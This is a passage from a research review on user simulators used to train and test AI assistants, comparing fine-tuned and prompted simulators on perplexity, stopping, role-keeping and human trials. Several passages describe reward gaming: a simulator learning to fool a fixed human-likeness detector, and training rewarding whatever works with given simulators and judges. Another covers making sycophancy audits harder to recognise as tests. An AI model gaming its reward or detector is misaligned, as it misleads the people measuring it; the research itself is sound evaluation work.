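3. They added a special token after the last reply in each conversation. By learning to predict this token, the model learned when people stop.

A conversation with three user messages gave four training examples, one for each message and one for the ending.

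A developer needs a summary to direct the simulator towards a particular task, but the summaries are vague because a simulator given every detail would mostly repeat the description. As a result, UserLM's training included few long, exact instructions like those in τ-bench.

Prompted assistants rarely end a conversation, and the ending token addresses this fault. The researchers tested when simulators stopped on PRISM, a separate collection of 8,011 conversations. UserLM-8b, the larger of two versions, had an F1 score of 63.5 for stopping where the real user stopped, while GPT-4o scored 1.4. Fine-tuning can also make a simulator stop too soon. In *Controllable User Simulation* (2026), real WildChat users took an average of 4.31 turns, a simulator with ordinary fine-tuning took 3.55, and most of the prompted simulators took between 6.5 and 8.6.

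### Predicting what people wrote

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) × Σ_i log P(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}))

Here N is the number of tokens in the users' messages, and P is the probability the model assigned to the token the person wrote, given the text before it. Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

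The table gives the perplexity of each model on real users' messages when it also had the summary of what the user wanted.

| Model | WildChat | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, base | 29.09 | 53.54 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, assistant-trained | 16.08 | 20.80 |
| UserLM-1b | 7.78 | 10.33 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 48.13 | 40.86 |
| Llama 3 8B, assistant-trained | 21.40 | 36.29 |
| UserLM-8b | 4.33 | 7.42 |

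On WildChat, UserLM-8b typically gave the right token a probability of about 23% (1/4.33), compared with about 5% for the assistant-trained model of the same size and 2% for the base model.

The untuned base models predicted users worse than the assistants did, at both sizes and on both collections, which suggests that assistant training is not the only thing that stops a model from writing like a user. A likely reason is that base models have had little practice with the chat format, so they have little basis for predicting a short, casual request after a one-sentence summary. Assistant training includes many such requests as context, even though it does not score the model's predictions of them. A lack of general ability is a less likely explanation, because the larger base model did worse than the smaller one on WildChat.

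Removing assistant training is therefore not enough, because the base model also needs examples of what users write. Even with those examples, a model with low perplexity may still simulate a customer who fails to object to a bad offer, because perplexity depends heavily on wording.

### Giving way less often

Naous and colleagues come closer to measuring over-cooperation when they test how well a simulator stays in the user role. A simulator fails the role test if it answers its own question, and the intent test if it accepts a change of subject. Prompted assistants often failed both, but the fine-tuned models rarely did.

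| Simulator | Passed the role test | Passed the intent test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 39% | 71% |
| GPT-4o mini, prompted | 80% | 89% |
| Llama 3 8B, assistant-trained and prompted | 63% | 78% |
| UserLM-8b, fine-tuned from the base model | 94% | 95% |
| The same fine-tuning from the assistant-trained model | 95% | 98% |

A simulator can pass these tests without simulating a user well. The role test only checks whether the message contains one or two of the possible answers, so an irrelevant message would pass. The intent test counts repeating the original question word for word as a success, and UserLM-8b sometimes does this. The scores probably overstate its ability somewhat, but the improvement over prompted assistants is large.

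The last two rows are the most relevant to the cause of excess cooperativeness. After both models were fine-tuned on human messages, the one that had been through assistant training gave in no more often than the one that had not. In these tests, the fine-tuning seems to have removed the excess cooperativeness whether or not the model had assistant training first.

In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) studied when simulated users criticise an assistant. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 base models on WildChat and compared them with prompted, assistant-trained versions. Each simulator wrote the next user message at 9,484 points in real conversations, and an F1 score measured how well its criticism coincided with the real user's.

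| Model | Prompted assistant: F1 for criticism | Fine-tuned base model: F1 for criticism | Prompted assistant: perplexity | Fine-tuned base model: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.3 | 72.1 | 17.48 | 4.05 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 67.1 | 74.4 | 13.41 | 3.33 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 72.4 | 73.8 | 15.26 | 3.30 |

Fine-tuning improved the prediction of users' wording at every model size, but its advantage in predicting criticism almost disappeared in the largest model. A prompted Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 79.0, higher than all of the fine-tuned models, but it may have had an unfair advantage because it had also labelled the real users' reactions and judged the simulators' messages. Still, the results suggest that a capable assistant can often predict when a person would complain, even if it does not word the complaint as a person would.

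### Starting from a base model or an assistant

Naous and colleagues fine-tuned the base and assistant-trained versions of Llama 3 8B on the same human messages. This is the most direct test here of whether the effects of assistant training persist in a simulator after fine-tuning.

| Measure | From the assistant-trained model | From the base model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on PRISM | 27.25 | 7.42 | — |
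| Variety of words in first messages | 89.0 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| Overlap with the wording of the summary | 8.9% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Stopping where the real user stopped (F1) | 57.0 | 63.5 | — |
| A detector's confidence that a person wrote the message | 56.5% | 80.2% | 90.2% |

Starting from the base model gave better results on all five measures. Even after about a million training examples, the model that started from an assistant-trained version copied more from its summary and was easier to identify as AI. This is good evidence that assistant training has lasting effects on how a simulator writes. The effect did not extend to the role and intent tests, which are closer to what makes a counterpart easy to deal with.

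Other researchers have had good results from assistant-trained models. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the base and assistant versions of a very small model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, on 87,677 real technical-support conversations between people. A classifier trained to tell each simulator's messages from real customers' messages was right 78% of the time for the simulator that started from the assistant and 86% for the one that started from the base model, where 50% would be chance. The simulator that started from the assistant also followed its role description better in whole conversations, with an average rating of 4.12 out of 5 against 3.56.

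This reverses Naous and colleagues' finding. The models were much smaller, and the role descriptions were more detailed than UserLM's summaries. In one description, the customer's television decoder will not turn on, and the customer has already checked the cables and is willing to exchange the decoder. A model that has already learned to follow instructions may have an advantage with such detailed descriptions, especially when it is too small to learn to follow them easily from the new data.

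Sixteen volunteers from the researchers' company also compared conversations without knowing which were real. They rated the better Qwen simulator's conversations about as realistic as real ones, and GPT-4o mini's the least realistic. They did not rate the version that started from the base model. The same model played both the customer and the support agent, so these ratings do not apply to the customer alone.

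Two simulators for general chat also began as assistants. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) built SFTUser from an assistant-trained Qwen model in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) built UserLM-2.0, the successor to UserLM, from an assistant-trained Llama model in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*. After fine-tuning alone, 68.2% of UserLM-2.0's conversations passed a naturalness test, compared with 50.2% for UserLM-8b. UserLM-2.0 was also trained on a newer version of WildChat with single-message conversations removed, so the starting model was not the only difference. But the result shows that a simulator can sound more human than the original UserLM without starting from a base model.

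### A lower score for GPT-4o

Naous and colleagues then tested how an assistant performs when UserLM-8b is the user. They chose 65 tasks, all either math word problems or short Python programs. GPT-4o was the assistant in every conversation. They ran each simulator on every task ten times and counted a conversation as a success if any of the assistant's answers was correct.

GPT-4o succeeded in 74.6% of conversations when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and in 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues conclude that UserLM gives a more realistic estimate because its simulated users are less direct and more varied. Its conversations about the same task ranged from about two turns to seven, while those with the prompted GPT-4o as the user usually took four or five. UserLM also added demands not in the task in 43.8% of conversations, such as a name for the function or a ban on certain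 built-in commands.

No people attempted these tasks, so 57.4% is a lower estimate but not necessarily a more accurate one. The drop is also very uneven:

| | Maths: GPT-4o as the user | Maths: UserLM-8b | Programming: GPT-4o as the user | Programming: UserLM-8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's success | 85% | 46% | 70% | 63% |
| Share of the task's information that the user gave | 97.1% | 76.5% | 79.1% | 76.6% |

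The overall averages imply that about 20 of the 65 tasks were maths problems. Those tasks account for roughly 12 of the 17 points that GPT-4o lost. They are also the tasks where UserLM-8b gave much less information than the prompted simulator.

### UserLM as a τ-bench customer

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, Zhou and colleagues compared 31 simulators, including UserLM-8b, with people on τ-bench. UserLM-8b scored 62.0 on USI, their 0–100 measure of how closely a simulator resembles people, while GPT-4o scored 71.2 and the best simulator scored 76.0. UserLM's size does not fully explain its low score, because Qwen2.5-7B, a prompted assistant of about the same size, scored 69.5.

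UserLM had learned in training to reveal information gradually in a chat, but as a τ-bench customer it did the opposite. Its messages contained an average of 4.8 order numbers, email addresses and similar details, compared with 2.6 for people. It expressed certainty in 10.6% of its messages, compared with 1.0% for people. It also sometimes opened the conversation as the service agent, with a line such as "Hi, I'm a customer service agent". UserLM started from a base model, so a simulator can confuse the two roles even without assistant training.

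Real WildChat users made their own requests to a chatbot, so UserLM had not learned to follow a page of someone else's wishes and keep the details straight, as a τ-bench customer must. It scored much better, at 80.0, on the USI component for reactions to errors, so it kept at least one human-like trait in the new setting.

The tested agent succeeded less often with UserLM than with people, as it did with the other specially fine-tuned simulators. Zhou and colleagues think UserLM had trouble following the role description. UserLM's low USI supports this view, though an evaluator could take the agent's lower success rate as a sign that UserLM is a realistic, demanding customer. Zhou and colleagues did not test their view by, for example, counting the conversations in which UserLM left out something essential.

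### Could the 57.4% have the same cause?

Missing information could explain most of the drop in maths. The researchers classed every piece of information in the maths problems as necessary, so an assistant that never receives one of those pieces can usually only guess the answer.

Suppose that GPT-4o solves 85% of the problems for which it gets all the information and none of the others. Its score of 46% would then mean that UserLM fully described the problem in 54% of conversations (0.46 / 0.85). Conversations included 76.5% of the information on average, so the remaining ones would have to include about half. These numbers are plausible, so GPT-4o could have lost all of those points without being any worse at dealing with an indirect user. The paper does not report how many conversations included all the information, so readers cannot check this explanation.

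Some of the difficulty also came from how the researchers ran the test. They discarded any UserLM message longer than 25 words because longer ones tended to reveal the whole problem. Real WildChat users averaged 113 words per message in *Controllable User Simulation*, although a few very long messages may have raised that average. They also stopped UserLM from ending conversations and filtered out its repeated messages. The researchers applied these rules only to UserLM, to make up for the faults of a small model. The prompted simulators were told to split up their information but had no word limit.

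The smaller drop in programming is harder to explain this way, since both simulators gave a similar share of the information. Naous and colleagues suggest that UserLM's unusual wording may have made those tasks harder. The requirements it invented may also have contributed, because a program that follows them could fail the original tests.

Gul and colleagues found the same weakness on a larger set of tasks. They took 2,000 real users' goals, divided each into one to seven pieces of information, and measured how many pieces each simulator mentioned. UserLM-8b mentioned 88% of the pieces when a goal had one and 47% when it had seven, and averaged 64.2% overall. The real users averaged 96.0%, though they were bound to do well because the goals came from their own conversations. More than half of UserLM-8b's conversations also failed a basic check for copied text, repeated messages and switching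 to the assistant's role.

Gul and colleagues warn that when a simulator omits requirements, the assistant can wrongly appear to be at fault. This applies to the 57.4% figure. Part of the drop may reflect how people really behave, but the maths results suggest that much of it comes from users who never finished explaining the problem.

### Rewarding completeness and naturalness together

To fix these omissions without losing the human style, Gul and colleagues gave UserLM-2.0 a second stage of training with reinforcement learning. The reward for a simulated conversation was:

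r = r_quality × (r_coverage + r_naturalness + r_termination)

The quality term is 1 if the conversation passes the basic check and 0 if it fails, which cancels the whole reward. Coverage is the share of the required information that the user gives. Termination rewards ending the conversation once all of that information has come up and penalises ending it earlier. Naturalness is 1 if a detector classifies the user's messages as written by a real person and 0 if not.

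The simulator learned to fool a fixed detector within 75 training steps by writing longer messages in fewer turns. Gul and colleagues therefore retrained the detector every 25 steps on the simulator's latest conversations. Without this retraining, the finished simulator passed their naturalness test in only 11.3% of conversations.

They call a conversation valid if it passes the basic check, ends properly, includes at least 80% of the required information and fools at least one of three detectors.

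| User | Information given | Passed the naturalness test | Valid conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% |
| UserLM-8b | 64.2% | 50.2% | 13.0% |
| UserLM-2.0, fine-tuning only | 76.0% | 68.2% | 27.8% |
| UserLM-2.0, with reinforcement learning | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| People | 96.0% | 100% | 80.2% |

UserLM-2.0 also volunteered less information at the start than prompted assistants did. Real users gave about 56% of their information in the first message, while two prompted assistants gave 70–77%. However, the second stage of training made the simulator easier for two of the three detectors to recognise, and the small rise in naturalness came from the third. All the tests used WildChat goals and a single assistant, so they do not show whether UserLM-2.0 would simulate a τ-bench customer better than its predecessor.

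Another method tells the simulator what kind of action the user should take in each turn and lets it choose the words. *Intent Speaks Louder* (2026) does this with a fine-tuned simulator called UserIDA. If the assistant asks for missing information, for example, the instruction might be to change the subject instead of answering. UserIDA followed its instructions in 86.6% of turns, 24.3 percentage points more than the best earlier purpose-built simulator. A developer could use such instructions to make a simulated user less cooperative, but would still need data from real conversations to know how often people change the subject.

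### Human-like messages in an artificial audit

Researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program let Petri's auditor, which is an ordinary assistant model, call a base model solely to write the user's messages.

To build the prompt writers, they had Claude Haiku 4.5 briefly describe the first message of each of many WildChat conversations. They then fine-tuned two base models to turn a description back into the message. They gave a third, Llama 3.1 405B, no extra training but put many pairs of descriptions and messages in its prompt. A judge model found it much harder to distinguish these three models' messages from real ones than to distinguish Haiku's, even when Haiku also had many examples to copy.

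This helps explain why the untuned base models had poor perplexity. A base model may predict users badly when given only a summary, but it can imitate them well with enough examples in its prompt. The comparison with Haiku also suggests that an assistant keeps its own style even when given examples of human writing, but it does not isolate the effect of assistant training, because Haiku and Llama are different models.

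The researchers then gave the Llama prompt writer to Petri's auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for 50 audits of sycophancy. A judge compared the audits with real WildChat conversations in which the user was in an unusual or vulnerable situation. The realism win rate rose from 23% to 47% for the first message alone, close to the ideal of 50%, but did not improve for whole audits.

The judge's reasoning shows why. It cited unrealistic user behaviour in 21% of the ordinary audits but only 7% of those with the prompt writer. However, it still often noted that the conversation seemed designed to test a harmful situation, such as a mental health crisis, or that events followed too neat a story, with the user raising the pressure step by step.

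Better wording cannot remove either clue, because the auditor still decides what happens and describes each message for the base model to write. The base model's examples were also all opening messages, so they did not show how a person reacts to a disappointing answer or loses interest halfway through.

An auditor can do more about the neat story than about the harmful subject, the other remaining clue. When the judge mistook a real conversation for an audit, it often cited a harmful subject but rarely a neat story. The neat story is therefore a fault of the audits themselves, and the researchers suggest having the auditor plan more natural conversations. They did not measure whether the more human-sounding users were less agreeable, or whether these users changed how sycophantic the tested model was.

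## Assistants trained with simulated users and tested on people

Developers now train assistants by reinforcement learning in conversation with simulated users, because people could not supply enough practice conversations. If the simulated user states every requirement at once, training gives the assistant no incentive to ask about requirements, and this fault affects everyone who uses the finished product.

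Researchers can also judge a simulator by training an assistant with it and seeing whether people prefer the result. Suh and colleagues, who built the fine-tuned simulator SFTUser, did this.

### How the training works

The researchers trained copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, each with a different simulated user. Everything else stayed the same. A training conversation has four steps:

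1. The simulator gets a summary of what a real WildChat user wanted, which the assistant cannot see.
2. The two talk until the user ends the conversation or has sent five messages.
3. Two judge models, which can see the summary, rate the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10. Their average is the reward.
4. The assistant has five conversations from the same starting point, and training makes its replies in the better ones more likely.

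The training method, GRPO, calculates how much better each conversation was than the others in its group:

A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

Here r_i is the reward for conversation i, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training rewards the assistant for anything that works with this simulator and these judges, whether or not it would work with people. One training run used about 100,000 simulated conversations.

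All four simulated users in the main comparison came from the same model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct:

- RPUser1 role-plays a user from a prompt and writes every message itself. The prompt, adapted from *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), asks for vague early demands, little effort and occasional mistakes.
- RPUser2 has the same prompt, but the opening message comes from a real WildChat user.
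- RPUser3 also gets a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user or a careless typist.
- SFTUser starts with a real opening message too, but it has learned to write the later ones from 268,636 WildChat conversations.

### The trial with people

In the human trial, 283 people recruited through Prolific each worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. At every turn they saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side, chose the better one and explained why. Each conversation lasted at least five turns and continued from the chosen reply each time.

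The win rate counts a tie as half a win, so W wins and T ties in n comparisons give a win rate of (W + 0.5 × T) / n. Each row below covers at least 90 people and 450 choices.

| Comparison | Win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with SFTUser, against the initial assistant | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with SFTUser, against trained with RPUser1 | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |
| Trained with RPUser1, against the initial assistant | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |

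Training with the fine-tuned user improved the assistant modestly, since people still preferred the initial assistant about 42% of the time. Training with the role-played user produced no detectable improvement in the trial.

Tests with simulated users had suggested otherwise. The next table gives the judges' average ratings, rescaled to 0–100, when each assistant talked to different simulated users. SFTUser2 is a second fine-tuned simulator, built from other WildChat conversations, and none of the assistants had trained with it.

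| User in the test | Initial assistant | Trained with RPUser1 | Trained with SFTUser |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPUser1 | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| SFTUser | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| SFTUser2 | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

When RPUser1 is the test user, the two trained assistants look equally good and far better than the initial one. A developer relying on this test would have seen a 20-point improvement that people did not notice. Comparing transcripts could have shown that RPUser1 does not write like a person, but not that training with it would bring people no detectable benefit.

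Tests with the fine-tuned users ranked the two trained assistants correctly. But they still showed a 12-point gain for the RPUser1-trained assistant over the initial one, so a more realistic user did not make the scores fully reliable. The judge models may give high scores for qualities that matter little to people, and the simulated conversations covered many more subjects than the trial did.

### Real openings, personas and larger models

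SFTUser began its conversations with real messages and RPUser1 did not, so fine-tuning was not the only difference between the simulators in the human trial. Suh and colleagues compared all four simulators on WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks from real WildChat conversations. The assistant writes one reply per task, and three other judge models check it against about 11 requirements.

| Assistant | Requirements satisfied |
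|---|---|
| Initial | 51.1% |
| Trained with RPUser1 | 53.6% |
| Trained with RPUser2 (real opening) | 56.6% |
| Trained with RPUser3 (real opening and personas) | 57.7% |
| Trained with SFTUser | 61.5% |

Real opening messages account for 3.0 points of the 7.9-point gap between RPUser1 and SFTUser. Some of SFTUser's advantage in the human trial may therefore come from its opening messages, but people did not test the assistants trained with RPUser2 or RPUser3.

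Suh and colleagues count personas among the methods that improve a role-played user, but personas contributed little on their own. The assistant trained with personas beat the one trained without them in 51.0% of direct comparisons, with a margin of error of 2.8 points. It lost to the assistant trained with SFTUser in 58.5%.

A larger role-playing model helped little, if at all. Suh and colleagues tried RPUser3 with two newer models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, and report no significant gain. But the assistant trained with the 32B model beat the one trained with the 14B model in 53.3% of comparisons (±2.7 points), so size may have helped slightly. Size mattered more for fine-tuned users. Replacing the 14B version of SFTUser with a 32B version raised the share of requirements satisfied from 61.5% to 64.8%.

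Another assistant was trained without a simulator, by writing single replies within real WildChat conversations. It satisfied 61.0% of the requirements, almost as many as the SFTUser-trained assistant and more than any assistant trained with a role-played user. This method has an advantage on WildBench, which also asks for a single reply in an existing conversation.

SFTUser's advantage over RPUser1 was largest in creative writing (12.9 points), role-play (11.8) and editing (10.2). The difference was not significant in mathematics or coding. The human trial included only writing tasks, so its win rates are probably weak evidence about tasks with a single correct answer.

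### Simulators that rate the assistant

Dissatisfied users do not always complain, so Naous and colleagues built simulators that evaluate each reply (*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*). Before every message, the simulator writes a hidden note that records the user's thoughts, a rating from 1 to 5, whether the assistant followed the instruction, the type of reaction, and a short summary of any criticism or praise.

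Because WildChat does not record what its users thought, the researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro to infer it from the conversations, including the user's next message. This produced 238,636 notes, of which about 14% recorded criticism and 1% praise. The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma 3 base models to write both the note and the message, so the simulators learned from Gemini's guesses about what users thought.

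The ratings were checked against those that real users had given the assistant in 909 conversations. The table gives the rank correlation between the two sets.

| Model | Prompted simulator | Fine-tuned to write notes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.244 | 0.384 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.295 | 0.401 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.343 | 0.383 |

The improvement is statistically significant for the two smaller models but not for the largest. The notes also did not always help a simulator criticise at the right moments. The 27B simulator with notes had an F1 score of 69.9 for this, below the prompted version's 72.4.

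Naous and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen assistant with the 4B simulators. The reward came either from a separate judge model or from the simulator's own ratings. Before this training, the assistant satisfied 28.8% of WildBench's requirements.

| Simulated user | Source of the reward | Requirements satisfied | Computing operations (× 10¹⁹) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Judge | 39.8% | 5.26 |
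| Prompted | Simulator | 40.5% | 2.10 |
| Fine-tuned, no notes | Judge | 40.6% | 5.29 |
| Fine-tuned, with notes | Judge | 41.1% | 5.48 |
| Fine-tuned, with notes | Simulator | 41.4% | 2.45 |

The clearest benefit is the lower cost, but that comes from dropping the judge, because the prompted simulator's own ratings saved just as much. The gains in quality are small. When both simulators supplied their own ratings, the one with notes produced an assistant only 0.9 points better, and some assistants' results varied by about that much when they repeated the same tasks.

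These figures also weaken the case for fine-tuned users in general. With a judge and real opening messages, the fine-tuned user without notes was only 0.8 points better than the prompted one. The gap was 5.1 points in the most similar comparison by Suh and colleagues, which also used a 1.5B assistant. The later study had no human trial, and it used smaller simulators and shorter conversations. Each conversation had at most two simulated messages, so an unrealistic user may have had less opportunity to do harm. Using a simulator's own ratings as the reward is also risky, because simulated customers have often judged an agent more kindly than people do.

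### Role-played users that trained useful assistants

Other trials show that people can benefit from assistants trained with a role-played user. In *CollabLLM*, Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with GPT-4o mini as the user. They rewarded each reply according to how the simulated conversation went afterwards, based on task success, a judge's rating of engagement and a penalty for length. In a trial of writing tasks with 201 people, satisfaction was 17.6% higher than with the original model, and the work took 10.4% less time.

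Suh and colleagues adapted their role-playing prompt and human trial from *CollabLLM*, but found no gain with RPUser1. Their assistant was smaller, and their reward measured only helpfulness. The trials also differed, because each *CollabLLM* participant used one assistant and rated it from 1 to 10, without a rival reply beside it. Any of these differences could explain the different results, so the 50.6% result does not show that role-played users are useless for training.

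A narrower task gives further evidence. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant to ask questions before it describes an image for another model to generate. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid k details from each, and gave the full version to a prompted simulator, which had instructions to answer only what the assistant asked. The reward was the share of hidden details that the assistant recovered:

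u = (1/k) × Σ_i χ_i(y)

The term χ_i(y) is 1 if the final description y contains hidden detail i, and 0 otherwise.

Afterwards, 76 people tried to recreate photographs in 456 rounds, and could stop answering questions whenever they liked. They answered an average of 2.81 questions from the trained assistant and 4.90 from the untrained one. They also finished sooner with the trained assistant, although they read and wrote more words. Its questions and their answers increased the image's similarity to the photograph by 0.016, compared with 0.009 for the untrained assistant, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

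This simulated user was patient and answered every question, but it volunteered nothing, so the assistant had to learn what to ask. The reward also depended on known facts rather than a judge's general impression. Training with an impatient user did not help. When both assistants were tested with impatient simulated users, the one trained with a patient user recovered 69.1% of the hidden details, and the one trained with an impatient user recovered 65.9%.

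### Less cooperation or a different style?

The human trial by Suh and colleagues shows that the choice of simulator can make a difference to people who use the assistant, but it does not show which of the simulator's qualities are responsible. SFTUser is closer than the role-played users to real people in message length, spelling mistakes, sentiment and when it ends a conversation. It also withholds more information, but the researchers did not vary that separately. Participants often called the SFTUser-trained assistant more personal and natural, which could be because it trained with less cooperative users or because it trained with more varied ones. The trial also does not test whether assistant training caused RPUser1's faults, because SFTUser and RPUser1 come from the same assistant-trained model.

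*MIMESIS*, by Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), targets difficult behaviour more directly. The researchers trained a simulator on human conversations and on 13 realistic habits, such as changing requirements and not cooperating with requests for clarification. Agents trained with this simulator did better with nine unfamiliar simulators than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. This is evidence that the agents learned something general, but the nine test users were simulators too, and the simulator's training changed much more than its cooperativeness.

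In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) isolated one part of cooperation and got a less encouraging result. They kept the simulated user the same but randomly replaced up to 40% of its sentences with a note that they were inaudible. They trained customer-service and booking agents on either complete or incomplete messages, then tested them on both.

| Qwen3.5-4B agent, tested with 40% of sentences missing | Customer service | Booking |
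|---|---|---|
| Trained with complete messages | 41.2% | 74.6% |
| Trained with 40% of sentences missing | 39.2% | 74.8% |

Training the agents on incomplete messages did not prepare them to handle such messages. Bao and colleagues got better results by changing how the agent learned. Before each action, the agent wrote down what the task needed, what was missing and how it was trying to fill the gap. The training method could then compare the agent's choices across conversations that had reached the same situation, instead of giving every turn in a conversation the same credit. With 40% of sentences missing in both training and testing, this raised a smaller agent's booking success rate from 72.0% to 76.8%.

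Removing sentences from a simulated user's messages only roughly imitates a guarded customer. The simulated user responds as if it has said everything and will repeat the missing information if asked, whereas a real customer may not want to answer.
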